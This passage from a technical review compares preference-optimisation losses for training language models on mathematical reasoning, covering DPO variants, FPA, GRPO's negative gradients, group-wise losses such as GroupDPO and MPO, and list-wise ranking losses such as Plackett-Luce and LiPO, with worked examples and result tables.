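If A's log-probability falls by 5 and D's by 10, DPO has a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. With λ = 1, DPOP subtracts 5 from the margin, and the loss becomes 4.5. If A's log-probability has not fallen, the penalty is zero and the loss equals DPO's.

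In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, remedies of this kind give the right solution's gradient more weight than the wrong one's. If the right and wrong solutions' gradients have squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the right solution's probability rises only if its relative weight is above 5/4, and the wrong solution's probability falls only if that weight is below 9/5. Yang and colleagues reach a similar balance by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a number slightly below 1, which raises the preferred response's probability but reduces the margin between the two responses.

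Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added a simpler positive-likelihood term, the negative log-probability of the right solution divided by its length. For GSM8K, they sampled 30 solutions to each problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat, formed ten right-wrong pairs per problem and trained on them. They then repeated the process with samples from the updated model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each of the three middle columns shows a single round of training.

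| Test | Before | Right solutions only | DPO | DPO plus positive term | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 73.1% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 17.7% | 20.8% |

On GSM8K, DPO with and without the extra term used the same pairs, so the 11.3-point difference comes from the loss. The right solutions' log-probabilities fell during plain DPO and rose with the extra term, as the displacement account predicts. The results on ARC-Challenge and MATH fit that account less well. On both, the right solutions' log-probabilities barely rose under DPO, but DPO added five points on ARC-Challenge and nothing on MATH. The change in these log-probabilities is evidently not enough to predict accuracy.

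Including wrong solutions in training still helped. Training only on right solutions also made wrong ones more likely, presumably because the two share so much text, and it scored eight points lower on GSM8K than training with the combined loss. On MATH the gap was only 0.9 points, so training only on right solutions could have produced most of the gain there.

Researchers still use the combination. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it in *ChainPrune* to train models to reason more briefly, and gave gradient entanglement as their reason for including the extra term.

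### Future Policy Approximation

To compare the problem across kinds of data, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on film reviews with one-token labels, on conversations and on solutions to MATH problems. The updates from preferred and rejected responses opposed each other far more strongly on MATH than on the other two. On MATH, wrong solutions had consistently larger gradients than right ones. MATH solutions were also much longer than the responses in the other datasets, so the comparison does not separate the effect of mathematics from that of length.

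Their starting point was Off-RL, an offline method that needs no pairs. It maximises

$$R \cdot \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $R$ is +1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The second factor is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It also sets the size of each update, so a wrong solution has less influence as it becomes less likely. By then, however, training may already have lowered the correct steps it shares with right solutions.

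Future Policy Approximation, or FPA, reduces that influence earlier. It estimates where training is heading by extending the change in the logits $h$ since the reference model:

$$h_{\text{future}} = h + \lambda (h - h_{\text{ref}})$$

FPA then weights each update by the solution's probability under this estimated future policy. Suppose a token in a wrong solution has only one alternative, and training has lowered its probability from 0.9 to 0.8. With λ = 2, the estimated future probability is 0.44. If every token in the solution were like this, FPA would nearly halve the update that Off-RL would make. The extrapolation seems fairly accurate. In one run, the policy at step 5,000 had a KL divergence of 12.69 from the policy at step 20,000. Extrapolating the earlier policy with λ = 2 reduced the divergence to 0.67.

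For the main comparison, Oh and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 12,000 MATH training problems and dropped the problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. RPO is DPO with Pang and colleagues' positive-likelihood term added.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.75% | 43.56% | 29.63% |
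| Right solutions only | 40.79% | 45.73% | 28.96% |
| DPO | 47.85% | 45.58% | 29.66% |
| RPO | 45.30% | 45.65% | 29.49% |
| DPOP | 44.94% | 47.15% | 25.04% |
| KTO | 46.23% | 46.36% | 29.32% |
| Off-RL | 46.26% | 47.38% | 29.67% |
| FPA | 51.77% | 49.39% | 30.86% |

FPA had the best average on all three models and reached similar accuracy to GRPO in much less time. Its lead on Qwen3-4B-Base remained when the researchers repeated training with three random seeds. Its lead over the next-best method was smaller in two code-generation comparisons, at 0.8 and 1.3 points.

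DPO's results fit less easily with the idea that similar pairs ruin it. DPO added 9.1 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, while RPO and DPOP, both designed to fix it, scored 2.6 and 2.9 points lower than DPO. DPOP beat DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but left Llama 4.6 points below its starting accuracy. With Qwen3-4B-Base, RPO beat DPO on GSM8K by 88.6% to 85.1%, which agrees with Pang and colleagues' result on that test. It lost to DPO on the six harder tests. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants significantly beat the original after correction for multiple testing.

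Displacement can also accompany a large improvement in accuracy. Under Off-RL, the log-probabilities of both right and wrong solutions fell during training, yet average accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 38.75% to 46.26%. Some of the lost probability must have gone to other right solutions, so much of this displacement was benign in Razin and colleagues' sense. It became harmful later in training, when Off-RL's accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 steps while FPA's stayed fairly stable. The accuracies in the table come from runs that the researchers stopped early based on validation results, so they probably don't reflect the worst of the damage. A similar collapse might also explain the very low MATH score of Xu and colleagues' DPO baseline.

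Oh and colleagues attribute most of FPA's benefit to weaker updates from wrong solutions, but their ablation only partly supports this. Applying FPA to wrong solutions alone raised the average from 46.26% to 47.89%, which is about level with DPO and less than a third of the full gain. Applying it to right solutions alone caused a collapse to 18.56%, because the extrapolation predicted that their probabilities would keep falling and so weakened their updates. Weakening the updates from wrong solutions therefore seems to be necessary for applying FPA to right solutions to work, rather than the main source of the gain. Halving the penalty for every wrong solution didn't help, with an average of 45.09%.

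Comparing single steps still leaves some overlap, since two versions of a step can share most of their words. On Lai and colleagues' Step-DPO data, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 47.27% with FPA and 44.22% with DPO.

### Wrong answers in GRPO

GRPO uses a whole group of fresh answers, but it also lowers the probability of the wrong ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong ones. For each problem, they made one GRPO update from the original model and measured how the right solutions' log-probabilities changed. Many fell with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and many barely rose with two small Qwen models. Deng and colleagues call both the falls and the very small gains *lazy likelihood displacement*.

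Right solutions gained the least probability where a wrong solution was almost right. In one example, a wrong solution lists all the primes below 30 correctly but leaves out 29 when it selects the odd ones, so its final answer is 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of such a solution equally, including the correct list. When the researchers ignored wrong solutions, the right ones gained much more probability on most problems. But average accuracy over five mathematics tests was lower, at 39.84% against 41.14% for ordinary GRPO. The difference is small, and about half of it comes from a single problem on a 30-question competition test, but it is no evidence that dropping the wrong solutions helps.

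The proposed remedy, NTHR, keeps the wrong solutions but reduces the penalty on some of their tokens. It compares the hidden embeddings at each token of a wrong solution with those in the group's right solutions, and reduces the penalty where the similarity would most lower the right answer's probability. In the primes example, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which are part of correct reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO in five comparisons, all on models of at most 3 billion parameters.

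*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that call search tools. Wrong responses lower the probability of right ones more when the two have similar embeddings, or when the model already assigns the wrong responses low probability. The second factor agrees with Mao and colleagues' account, in which the push on a response grows as its probability falls.

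*TTPO* (2026) notes that in standard GRPO, updates from the right solutions in a group help offset mistaken penalties on correct tokens in the wrong ones. TTPO applies GRPO only to wrong answers, which removes this offset, so it penalises only the half of the tokens that look most like errors. A DPO pair has just one right solution that can offset the wrong one.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that negative updates at tokens where the model was uncertain improved both average accuracy and the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. Lowering one token's probability raises the probabilities of the others, which helps if some of them lead to better reasoning.

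### Pairing or penalising

Displacement doesn't require pairing, since right solutions can also lose probability under Off-RL, which scores each solution on its own, and GRPO, which uses groups. KTO, which is point-wise like Off-RL, scored below DPO on two of Oh and colleagues' three models. Pairing may even provide some protection. Mao and colleagues describe how a model quickly collapses under a loss that raises the log-probability of preferred responses and independently lowers that of rejected ones. DPO's weight on each pair makes the penalty depend on the gap between the two responses, which slows the collapse, though it works poorly for near-identical solutions.

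The common cause is that these losses penalise the correct steps in a wrong solution as much as the mistake. Removing the penalty is rarely the best fix, since training on right solutions alone did much worse than DPO on Qwen3-4B-Base and about equally well on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It is more promising to reduce the penalty selectively, as NTHR does for individual tokens and FPA does for whole solutions.

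Pairing only near-identical solutions produces more entanglement than pairing A with F, which lists the divisors by hand. A group contains wrong solutions that resemble the right one, wrong solutions that don't, and often several right solutions, so a method like NTHR has more evidence for judging which tokens are worth keeping. GRPO's standard loss doesn't use this evidence, because it gives every token in a wrong solution the same negative advantage.

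## Losses that contrast all right answers with all wrong ones

An outcome checker divides a group into right and wrong answers but does not rank the answers within either set, so a group-wise loss for such data has to contrast the right answers with the wrong ones. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared four such losses under the same training conditions. All four use DPO's implicit reward, written $u$ here, as each answer's score. In the formulas below, $i$ runs over the $k$ right answers and $j$ over the $G-k$ wrong ones.

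### The four losses

*All-Pairs* applies the DPO loss to every right-wrong pair and takes the average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{All-Pairs}} = \frac{1}{k(G-k)} \sum_i \sum_j -\log \sigma(u_i - u_j)$$

*Margin* takes the averages first. It computes the mean score of each side and applies the DPO loss once, to the gap between the two means:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Margin}} = -\log \sigma(\bar{u}_{\text{right}} - \bar{u}_{\text{wrong}})$$

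*Softmax* compares each right answer with all the wrong ones together. Imagine a pool that contains one right answer and every wrong one, and a draw in which each answer's chance is proportional to $e^{u}$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance of drawing the right answer, averaged over the right answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Softmax}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_i -\log \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + \sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

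*On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this loss for systems that recommend products or films. It contrasts one item that a user chose with several that the user did not. Leng and colleagues extended it to several right answers.

*MPO*, from Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, puts the whole group in the pool. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the draw produces any right answer:

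$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_i e^{u_i}}{\sum_i e^{u_i} + \sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

With one right and one wrong answer, all four losses reduce to DPO. They differ in how they divide the update among more than two answers.

### Weights in a group of four

Take solutions A and B, which are right, H, which has the slip in its last line, and D, which uses the wrong method. Suppose that partway through training A has a score of 2, B has 0, H has 1 and D has −1. The policy has already favoured A over both wrong solutions, but H still outscores B. Differentiating each loss gives the weight with which it raises the score of a right answer or lowers that of a wrong one:

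| Loss | A (right, 2) | B (right, 0) | H (wrong, 1) | D (wrong, −1) | Total per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pairs | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Margin | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Softmax | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| MPO | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

All-Pairs puts most of its weight on B and H, the two answers that the policy has in the wrong order. Margin weights all answers on the same side equally, so A's large lead makes up for B's deficit. Softmax also gives B the most weight among the right answers, and it puts nearly nine tenths of its downward weight on H. MPO also mainly lowers high-scoring wrong answers, but among the right answers it mostly raises A, which is already ahead. Its loss can therefore become small while B still scores below H, as long as A's score is high enough. The policy may need only one reliable method to solve the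 problem, but a trainer who wants it to keep several would probably prefer All-Pairs or Softmax.

Chen and colleagues regard the extra weight on high-scoring wrong answers as a strength, because a recommender is most likely to output those answers. In mathematics, the extra weight has a drawback. H shares most of its text with the right solutions, so of all the wrong answers, it is the one whose penalty is most likely to lower their probability too.

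The losses also differ in how their weights depend on the policy's success rate. At the start of training, every score is zero, and All-Pairs and Margin give each side a total weight of one half, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. MPO's total is the fraction of the group that is wrong, so it falls from 0.63 with three right answers out of eight to 0.13 with seven. Softmax's total falls from 0.83 to 0.50 over the same change. MPO and Softmax therefore put more weight on problems that the policy usually fails, which is part of the context that Song found missing from pairs.

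### Less noise, same target

All-Pairs has a simple relation to DPO. Suppose DPO trains on one pair per group, with the right answer $I$ and the wrong answer $J$ drawn at random, and let $d_{ij}$ be the gradient of the DPO loss on answers $i$ and $j$. Every pair is equally likely, so for a given group the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ d_{IJ} \mid \text{group} \right] = \frac{1}{k(G-k)} \sum_i \sum_j d_{ij}$$

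The right-hand side is the All-Pairs gradient. The variance of the random-pair gradient splits into the part that comes from which group the trainer draws and the part that comes from which pair it draws within the group:

$$\mathrm{Var}(d_{IJ}) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[d_{IJ} \mid \text{group}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(d_{IJ} \mid \text{group})\big]$$

The first term is the variance of the All-Pairs gradient, and the second cannot be negative. All-Pairs therefore has the same expected gradient as random-pair DPO and no greater variance. This matches what Leng and colleagues saw in training, where the All-Pairs gradient was smaller and had fewer large spikes.

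The result is only about noise, because both methods minimise the same expected loss. A trainer could reach the same target with random pairs by using larger batches or more steps. The benefit of using every pair is also smaller than one might expect from the number of pairs. A group with eight right and eight wrong answers contains 64 pairs, but at the start of training every pair has the same weight. The average gradient over all 64 is then the mean gradient of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, up to a constant. Eight pairs that use each answer once give the same average. The other 56 pairs start to matter only when the scores spread out.

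In a balanced group, Margin and MPO also start with that same gradient, and Softmax starts with a larger one in the same direction. This may help explain why the four losses perform so similarly in practice.

Other ways of choosing pairs do change the target. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the DPO optimum in which each pair's term in the loss is weighted by the probability of sampling that pair. Always pairing the best answer with the worst therefore leads to a different policy from pairing at random. Margin, Softmax and MPO also change the target, because each applies a nonlinear function to several scores together. For the same reason, Wang, Zhao and colleagues found in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) that a multi-sample form of DPO gives a biased estimate when the number of samples is limited, although the variance is roughly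 inversely proportional to that number.

### The GroupDPO experiments

Leng and colleagues trained three models offline: Gemma-3-4B from Google, and OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI. All three had already been trained on example answers to follow instructions. Sixteen models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters, generated candidate answers to a general collection of prompts. The researchers scored the answers with a reward model, put the highest-scoring ones on the positive side and the lowest-scoring ones on the negative side, and then discarded the scores. The positive answers are therefore ones that the reward model scored highly, not ones that a checker marked right. Groups had 16 candidates for the two smaller models and eight for the largest.

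The online experiment is closer to the divisor problem. Qwen3-4B-Base sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program checked the final answers, so the number of right solutions varied from group to group.

Every run in the table included a positive-likelihood term, except those trained only on positive answers. The mathematics average covers six tests, or four for Gemma, which was too weak for the two hardest. The overall average adds nine tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions.

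| Training | Gemma-3-4B: maths / overall | OLMo-3-7B: maths / overall | OLMo-3.1-32B: maths / overall | Qwen3-4B online: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 / 27.9 | 32.0 / 39.0 | 39.0 / 47.3 | – |
| Positive answers only | 20.2 / 29.8 | 40.4 / 42.7 | 50.2 / 52.2 | 43.1 |
| DPO, random pair | 21.4 / 32.8 | 46.5 / 48.5 | 52.8 / 56.5 | 45.7 |
| DPO, best against worst | 21.4 / 31.7 | 51.1 / 50.5 | 59.4 / 58.4 | – |
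| Margin | 21.6 / 32.0 | 51.1 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 57.5 | 47.6 |
| MPO | 21.9 / 32.3 | 52.0 / 51.7 | 59.8 / 58.8 | 47.6 |
| All-Pairs | 22.3 / 31.8 | 52.2 / 52.0 | 59.6 / 59.6 | 46.6 |
| Softmax | 21.7 / 32.8 | 52.6 / 50.9 | 58.5 / 58.4 | 47.3 |

On the two OLMo models, every group loss beat random-pair DPO in mathematics by 4.6 to 7.0 points. On Gemma, the gains in mathematics were under a point, and no group loss improved the overall average. DPO with a different β reached 22.3% in mathematics on Gemma, matching the best group loss in the table. Leng and colleagues' conclusion that groups consistently outperform single pairs is too strong for Gemma. On the 32-billion-parameter model, three of the four group losses scored below DPO on the tests outside mathematics.

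The online gains were smaller, at 0.9 to 1.9 points, but they come from problems with checked answers, and DPO drew its pair from solutions the policy had to generate anyway. Leng and colleagues picked each online run's best checkpoint by its mathematics score, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh tests.

No group loss is clearly best. On OLMo-3-7B, their mathematics scores differ by at most 1.5 points, and their order changes from model to model. The choice of β matters much more for Softmax and All-Pairs. Raising it from 2 to 15 lowered Softmax's best mathematics score on OLMo-3-7B from 52.6% to 39.1% and All-Pairs' from 52.2% to 42.3%, while Margin's stayed near 51%. DPO did best at β = 2, the lowest value the researchers tried, so an even lower value might have narrowed its gap with the group losses.

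All-Pairs and random-pair DPO have the same expected gradient, and averaging the positive-likelihood term over eight answers instead of one doesn't change that term's expected gradient. The 5.7-point gap between the two methods on OLMo-3-7B must therefore come from noise and from the number of answers each run saw. Tuning could explain part of the gap, because Leng and colleagues used one learning rate for every method. Optimisers such as Adam scale each step by the size of recent gradients, so a noisy gradient makes less progress per step.

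### Which answers, and how many

The best-against-worst row in the table shows how much the choice of pair matters. On OLMo-3-7B, training on only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers raised DPO's mathematics score from 46.5% to 51.1%, four fifths of the gain from All-Pairs. On the 32-billion-parameter model, this pairing did better than both Margin and Softmax. The group losses kept small leads in the overall average on OLMo-3-7B, but choosing a better pair achieved most of their gain over a random pair with an eighth as many training answers.

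This comparison favours DPO in one respect, because DPO uses reward scores to pick the best and worst answers, and the group losses don't use those scores. A trainer with only a right-or-wrong checker cannot tell which answers are best and worst.

Leng and colleagues also varied the group size on OLMo-3-7B. The table gives the overall average. With a single pair, all the losses are the same as DPO, so the first column shows DPO with the β that each group loss used.

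| Loss | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (β = 15) | 43.3 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| MPO (β = 5) | 46.5 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| All-Pairs (β = 2) | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Softmax (β = 2) | 48.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 50.9 |

Going from two answers to eight added between 3.2 and 6.5 points. Doubling to 16 added at most 1.4, and Softmax's score fell by 0.9. The variance argument predicts diminishing returns, because each doubling removes at most half of the remaining sampling noise, but it does not predict Softmax's drop.

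*DynamicPO* (2026) suggests why adding wrong answers can hurt, based on experiments on recommendation. One multi-answer version of DPO scored 0.622 with one wrong item and 0.633 with three, but only 0.585 with 15, although its training loss kept falling. Another peaked with five wrong items and declined more gently. The paper proposes that most of the added items are easy to reject, and that their combined gradients outweigh those of the few near the decision boundary. Softmax gives easily rejected answers little weight, so this explanation fits its decline on OLMo rather poorly.

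In a chat experiment with Mistral-7B, Gupta and colleagues found that MPO beat DPO when it had several answers on both sides, but not when it set one preferred answer against all the others. The first version won 18.4% of length-adjusted comparisons and the second won 15.2%, against 16.6% for DPO.

*DGPO* (2026) uses solutions to a different problem as its negatives. It starts from 817 mathematics problems and has a language model write a reversed version of each, in which the original answer becomes a given. For example, a problem that asks for the mean of all three-digit palindromes becomes one that gives the mean and asks for their sum. A second model writes three solutions to each version. When the policy is trained on one version, the solutions to that version are the positives and the solutions to the other are the negatives. Most of the negatives are correct for their own version,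 so the contrast trains the policy to answer the question it is given.

The loss resembles MPO but uses length-adjusted log-probabilities instead of scores. A small extra network, the posterior head, estimates whether each solution matches its question and adjusts the solution's weight. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, average accuracy over five tests rose from 22.0% to 24.7%. Three additional problems on a 30-question competition test account for 2.0 points of that gain, and the score on that test over three runs was 6.7% with a standard deviation of 11.1 points. Without the posterior head, the average was 21.8%, slightly below the starting model. On the already post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, the average rose more, from 27.5% to 30.9%, but again mostly because of the competition test. *DGPO* therefore gives little evidence that contrasting groups improves reasoning by itself.

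### Collapse without a positive-likelihood term

The gains in *GroupDPO* depend on the positive-likelihood term. Leng and colleagues repeated the offline runs without it, at β = 2. On OLMo-3-7B, the group losses peaked between 38.2% and 42.9% in mathematics after 200 or 300 steps and then collapsed. At the end of training, at step 1,139, Margin scored 0.0%, MPO 0.1%, Softmax 2.1% and All-Pairs 3.1%, while random-pair DPO, also without the term, scored 42.8%. On Gemma, every method finished below the starting score of 19.5%, but DPO scored 10.8% and the group losses between 1.2% and 7.6%.

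Likelihood displacement explains the general pattern. Without the extra term, the average score of the positive answers fell sharply under all four group losses. With the term, the fall almost disappeared. It is less clear why group losses do worse than pairwise ones. With the term in place, all four group losses produced a wider gap between positive and negative answers than DPO did at the same β, so they may move the policy faster and make harmful changes appear sooner. It may also matter that the answers came from other models, and that a group run pushes down eight of them per prompt while DPO pushes down one.

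The collapse was less severe in online training, where the policy generated the answers itself and β was 5. Without the term, the group losses scored between 44.1% and 46.6% at their best checkpoints, compared with 43.5% for DPO. Adding the term raised their scores by 0.7 to 3.2 points. Several runs without it still collapsed after their best checkpoints, so these scores don't reflect that collapse.

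A pair-wise method without the positive-likelihood term is therefore safer than a group-wise one without it. For the same reason, comparing plain DPO with a group loss that includes the term would attribute part of the term's effect to grouping. Leng and colleagues avoid this by including the term in both losses.

### Training without holding the whole group in memory

A training program normally stores the intermediate results of the model's calculation, called activations, until it has used them to compute the gradient. Under a group loss, each answer's weight depends on the scores of all the others, so the obvious implementation keeps the activations for the whole group at once. With long answers, this can exceed the memory of an 80-gigabyte processor.

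One could instead split the group into pairs of one right and one wrong answer and process the pairs one at a time. This saves memory, but eight right and eight wrong answers form 64 pairs, so the model would process each answer eight times.

Leng and colleagues separate the weights from the gradients. The model first runs over every answer without storing activations, which gives the scores. The program then computes each answer's coefficient, the derivative of the group loss with respect to that answer's score:

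$$c_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i}$$

Finally, it treats these coefficients as constants and minimises the sum of $c_i u_i$ over all answers in the group, processing a few at a time. By the chain rule, the gradient of this sum equals that of the original loss at the current parameters. For the group of four under All-Pairs, the coefficients would be −0.08 for A, −0.25 for B, 0.25 for H and 0.08 for D. Recomputing the coefficients at every step prevents the approximation from drifting.

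Peak memory then hardly depends on the size of the group, but each answer needs one additional forward pass, and the time per step still grows with the number of answers. In a check on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the gradients from the two implementations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The differences came from rounding and the order of processing.

### Equal answers and equal compute

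*GroupDPO* equalises the number of prompts and training steps, but not the number of answers or the amount of compute. A run with groups of 16 trains on eight times as many answers as a DPO run with one pair per prompt, and each step takes correspondingly longer. The offline OLMo results suggest that a trainer who already has 16 answers per prompt should use them all, but they do not show whether using the same compute to train on more pairs would work as well.

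Gupta and colleagues come closer to equal budgets, though for chat rather than reasoning. They used AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's replies with those of a reference system and the score is adjusted to remove the advantage of longer replies. With Mistral-7B, MPO trained on a quarter of the training prompts beat DPO trained on half of them. MPO used four answers per prompt and DPO two, so the total number of answers was equal. MPO also scored higher at every checkpoint when the two methods had the same training time.

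Some of their larger gains are harder to interpret. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MPO won 49.0% of the length-adjusted comparisons and DPO won 40.3%, but the DPO figure came from an earlier paper, while MPO used new answers scored by a reward model. When the researchers trained models with both methods on the same stored data, MPO led by 1.5 to 1.8 points.

For mathematics, a fairer test would split each group of 16 answers into eight separate right-wrong pairs and compare DPO on those pairs with All-Pairs on the whole group. Both runs would use the same answers and the same positive-likelihood term, and their first updates would be identical, so any later difference would come from the 56 additional comparisons in All-Pairs.

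## Losses that learn from a ranked list

A teacher marking the eight divisor solutions might rank the correct ones (A, B and C) first, then H, which has a slip in its last line, then F and G, which miss some divisors, and finally D and E, which use a wrong method. List-wise losses are used to train a model on a ranking like this. Most of them come from *learning to rank*, the field concerned with training search engines to put the most relevant pages first.

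### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best candidate from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses the model in this form to train robots from ranked segments of their behaviour. If the candidates, listed from best to worst, have scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the probability of the ranking is

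$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

The last factor is always 1, because only one candidate is left. With two candidates, the formula reduces to $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose three candidates have scores 2, 1 and 0. The top candidate comes first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1) = 0.665$, and the middle one then comes ahead of the bottom one with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.731$. The correct order therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The reverse order has probability 0.024.

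To train a policy, one uses DPO's implicit rewards as the scores and minimises the negative logarithm of this product. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels at every stage, just as it does for a pair. Rafailov and colleagues had already described this version in the original DPO paper but did not test it.

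### RRHF, PRO and LiPO

The first list-wise methods for language models aimed to match human preferences in general, not to improve reasoning. *RRHF* (2023) used list-wise feedback, in the form of a list of responses scored by a reward model, but applied a hinge loss to each pair in the list independently. A hinge loss penalises a pair only until the better response leads by a set margin.

PRO, from *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023), uses the Plackett-Luce form. At each stage it contrasts the best remaining response with all the worse ones. It scores each response by its log-probability divided by its length, without a reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the full loss, which also includes temperatures that depend on the gaps between rewards, so a larger gap produces a stronger contrast.

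Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, argued that a loss based on order alone discards useful information. Take two lists of three responses, one with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The order is the same, so a plain Plackett-Luce loss treats the lists identically, although the second is close to a three-way tie. Their own loss, LiPO-λ, is the DPO loss summed over all pairs with different labels, with a weight on each pair borrowed from a search-ranking method called LambdaRank:

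$$\Delta_{ij} = \left| 2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j} \right| \cdot \left| \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)} \right|$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the label of response $i$ and $\tau_i$ is its position when the list is sorted by the policy's current scores. The first factor is large when the two labels differ a lot, and the second is large when the policy ranks the two responses far apart, especially if one of them is at the top. If the policy already has the right order, the pair made up of the top and bottom responses gets a weight of 0.49 in the first list and 0.01 in the second (with base-2 logarithms), so the near-tie has almost no effect on training.

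For the main experiments, a T5 model sampled eight responses to each prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair. Each response's label was its average chance of winning these comparisons. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in dialogue. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the output of trained policies with 770 million and 11 billion parameters to the dataset's reference text.

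| Loss | Summaries, 770M | Summaries, 11B | Dialogue, 770M | Dialogue, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 82.4% | 44.8% | 68.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 82.0% | 43.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 83.8% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The Plackett-Luce loss did no better than DPO trained on all pairs, so using the whole order at once did not help here. LiPO-λ led by 1.0 to 3.1 points, and each score had a 95% interval of about plus or minus one point. Human raters favoured LiPO-λ more clearly, choosing its summaries as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett-Luce. Liu, Qin and colleagues equate PRO with the plain Plackett-Luce loss, so their comparison does not test PRO's temperatures.

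A softmax loss over the whole list also did poorly, at 58.6% on summaries with the smaller policy. *LiPO* attributes this to its dense labels, because these losses suit sparse labels, such as clicks on search results. An outcome checker's zeros and ones are much more like clicks, so the result probably doesn't carry over to mathematics. None of the experiments included mathematics or code.

### Training on the ranking measure itself

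LambdaRank's weights are designed to raise discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search quality that sums $(2^{\psi_i}-1)/\log(1+\tau_i)$ over the list. Dividing by the value for the ideal order gives NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Swapping the top two responses lowers NDCG to 0.83 for the labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, but only to 0.996 for 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

A trainer cannot maximise NDCG directly by gradient descent. A small change in scores usually doesn't change any item's position, so the gradient is zero, and when two scores cross, NDCG jumps. *NeuralNDCG* (Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, 2021) solved this for search ranking by replacing the sort with a smooth approximation, in which each item occupies several positions in fractional amounts. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) applied NeuralNDCG to language models, and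 *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) built a similar loss from a differentiable sorting network. NDCG doesn't change when equally good answers swap places, which is an advantage over Plackett-Luce when a checker supplies the labels.

### Arbitrary orders among tied answers

A ranking loss assumes that each solution is better than the ones ranked below it. An outcome checker gives the correct solutions A, B and C one score and the five wrong solutions another, so a trainer using the Plackett-Luce loss has to invent an order within each set.

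The effect is easy to calculate at the start of training, when all the implicit rewards are zero. The loss pushes each candidate's score up by 1, because the ranking selects it at its own stage, and down by its chance of selection at every stage up to that one. With eight candidates these chances are 1/8, 1/7, 1/6 and so on, which gives:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
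| Push on the score | +0.88 | +0.73 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.12 | −0.22 | −0.72 | −1.72 |

Only three solutions are right, so the loss raises the scores of the two wrong solutions ranked fourth and fifth. The teacher ranks H fourth, and raising its score may help because almost all of its text is correct. In an arbitrary order, D might be fourth, and the loss would then reinforce the wrong method.

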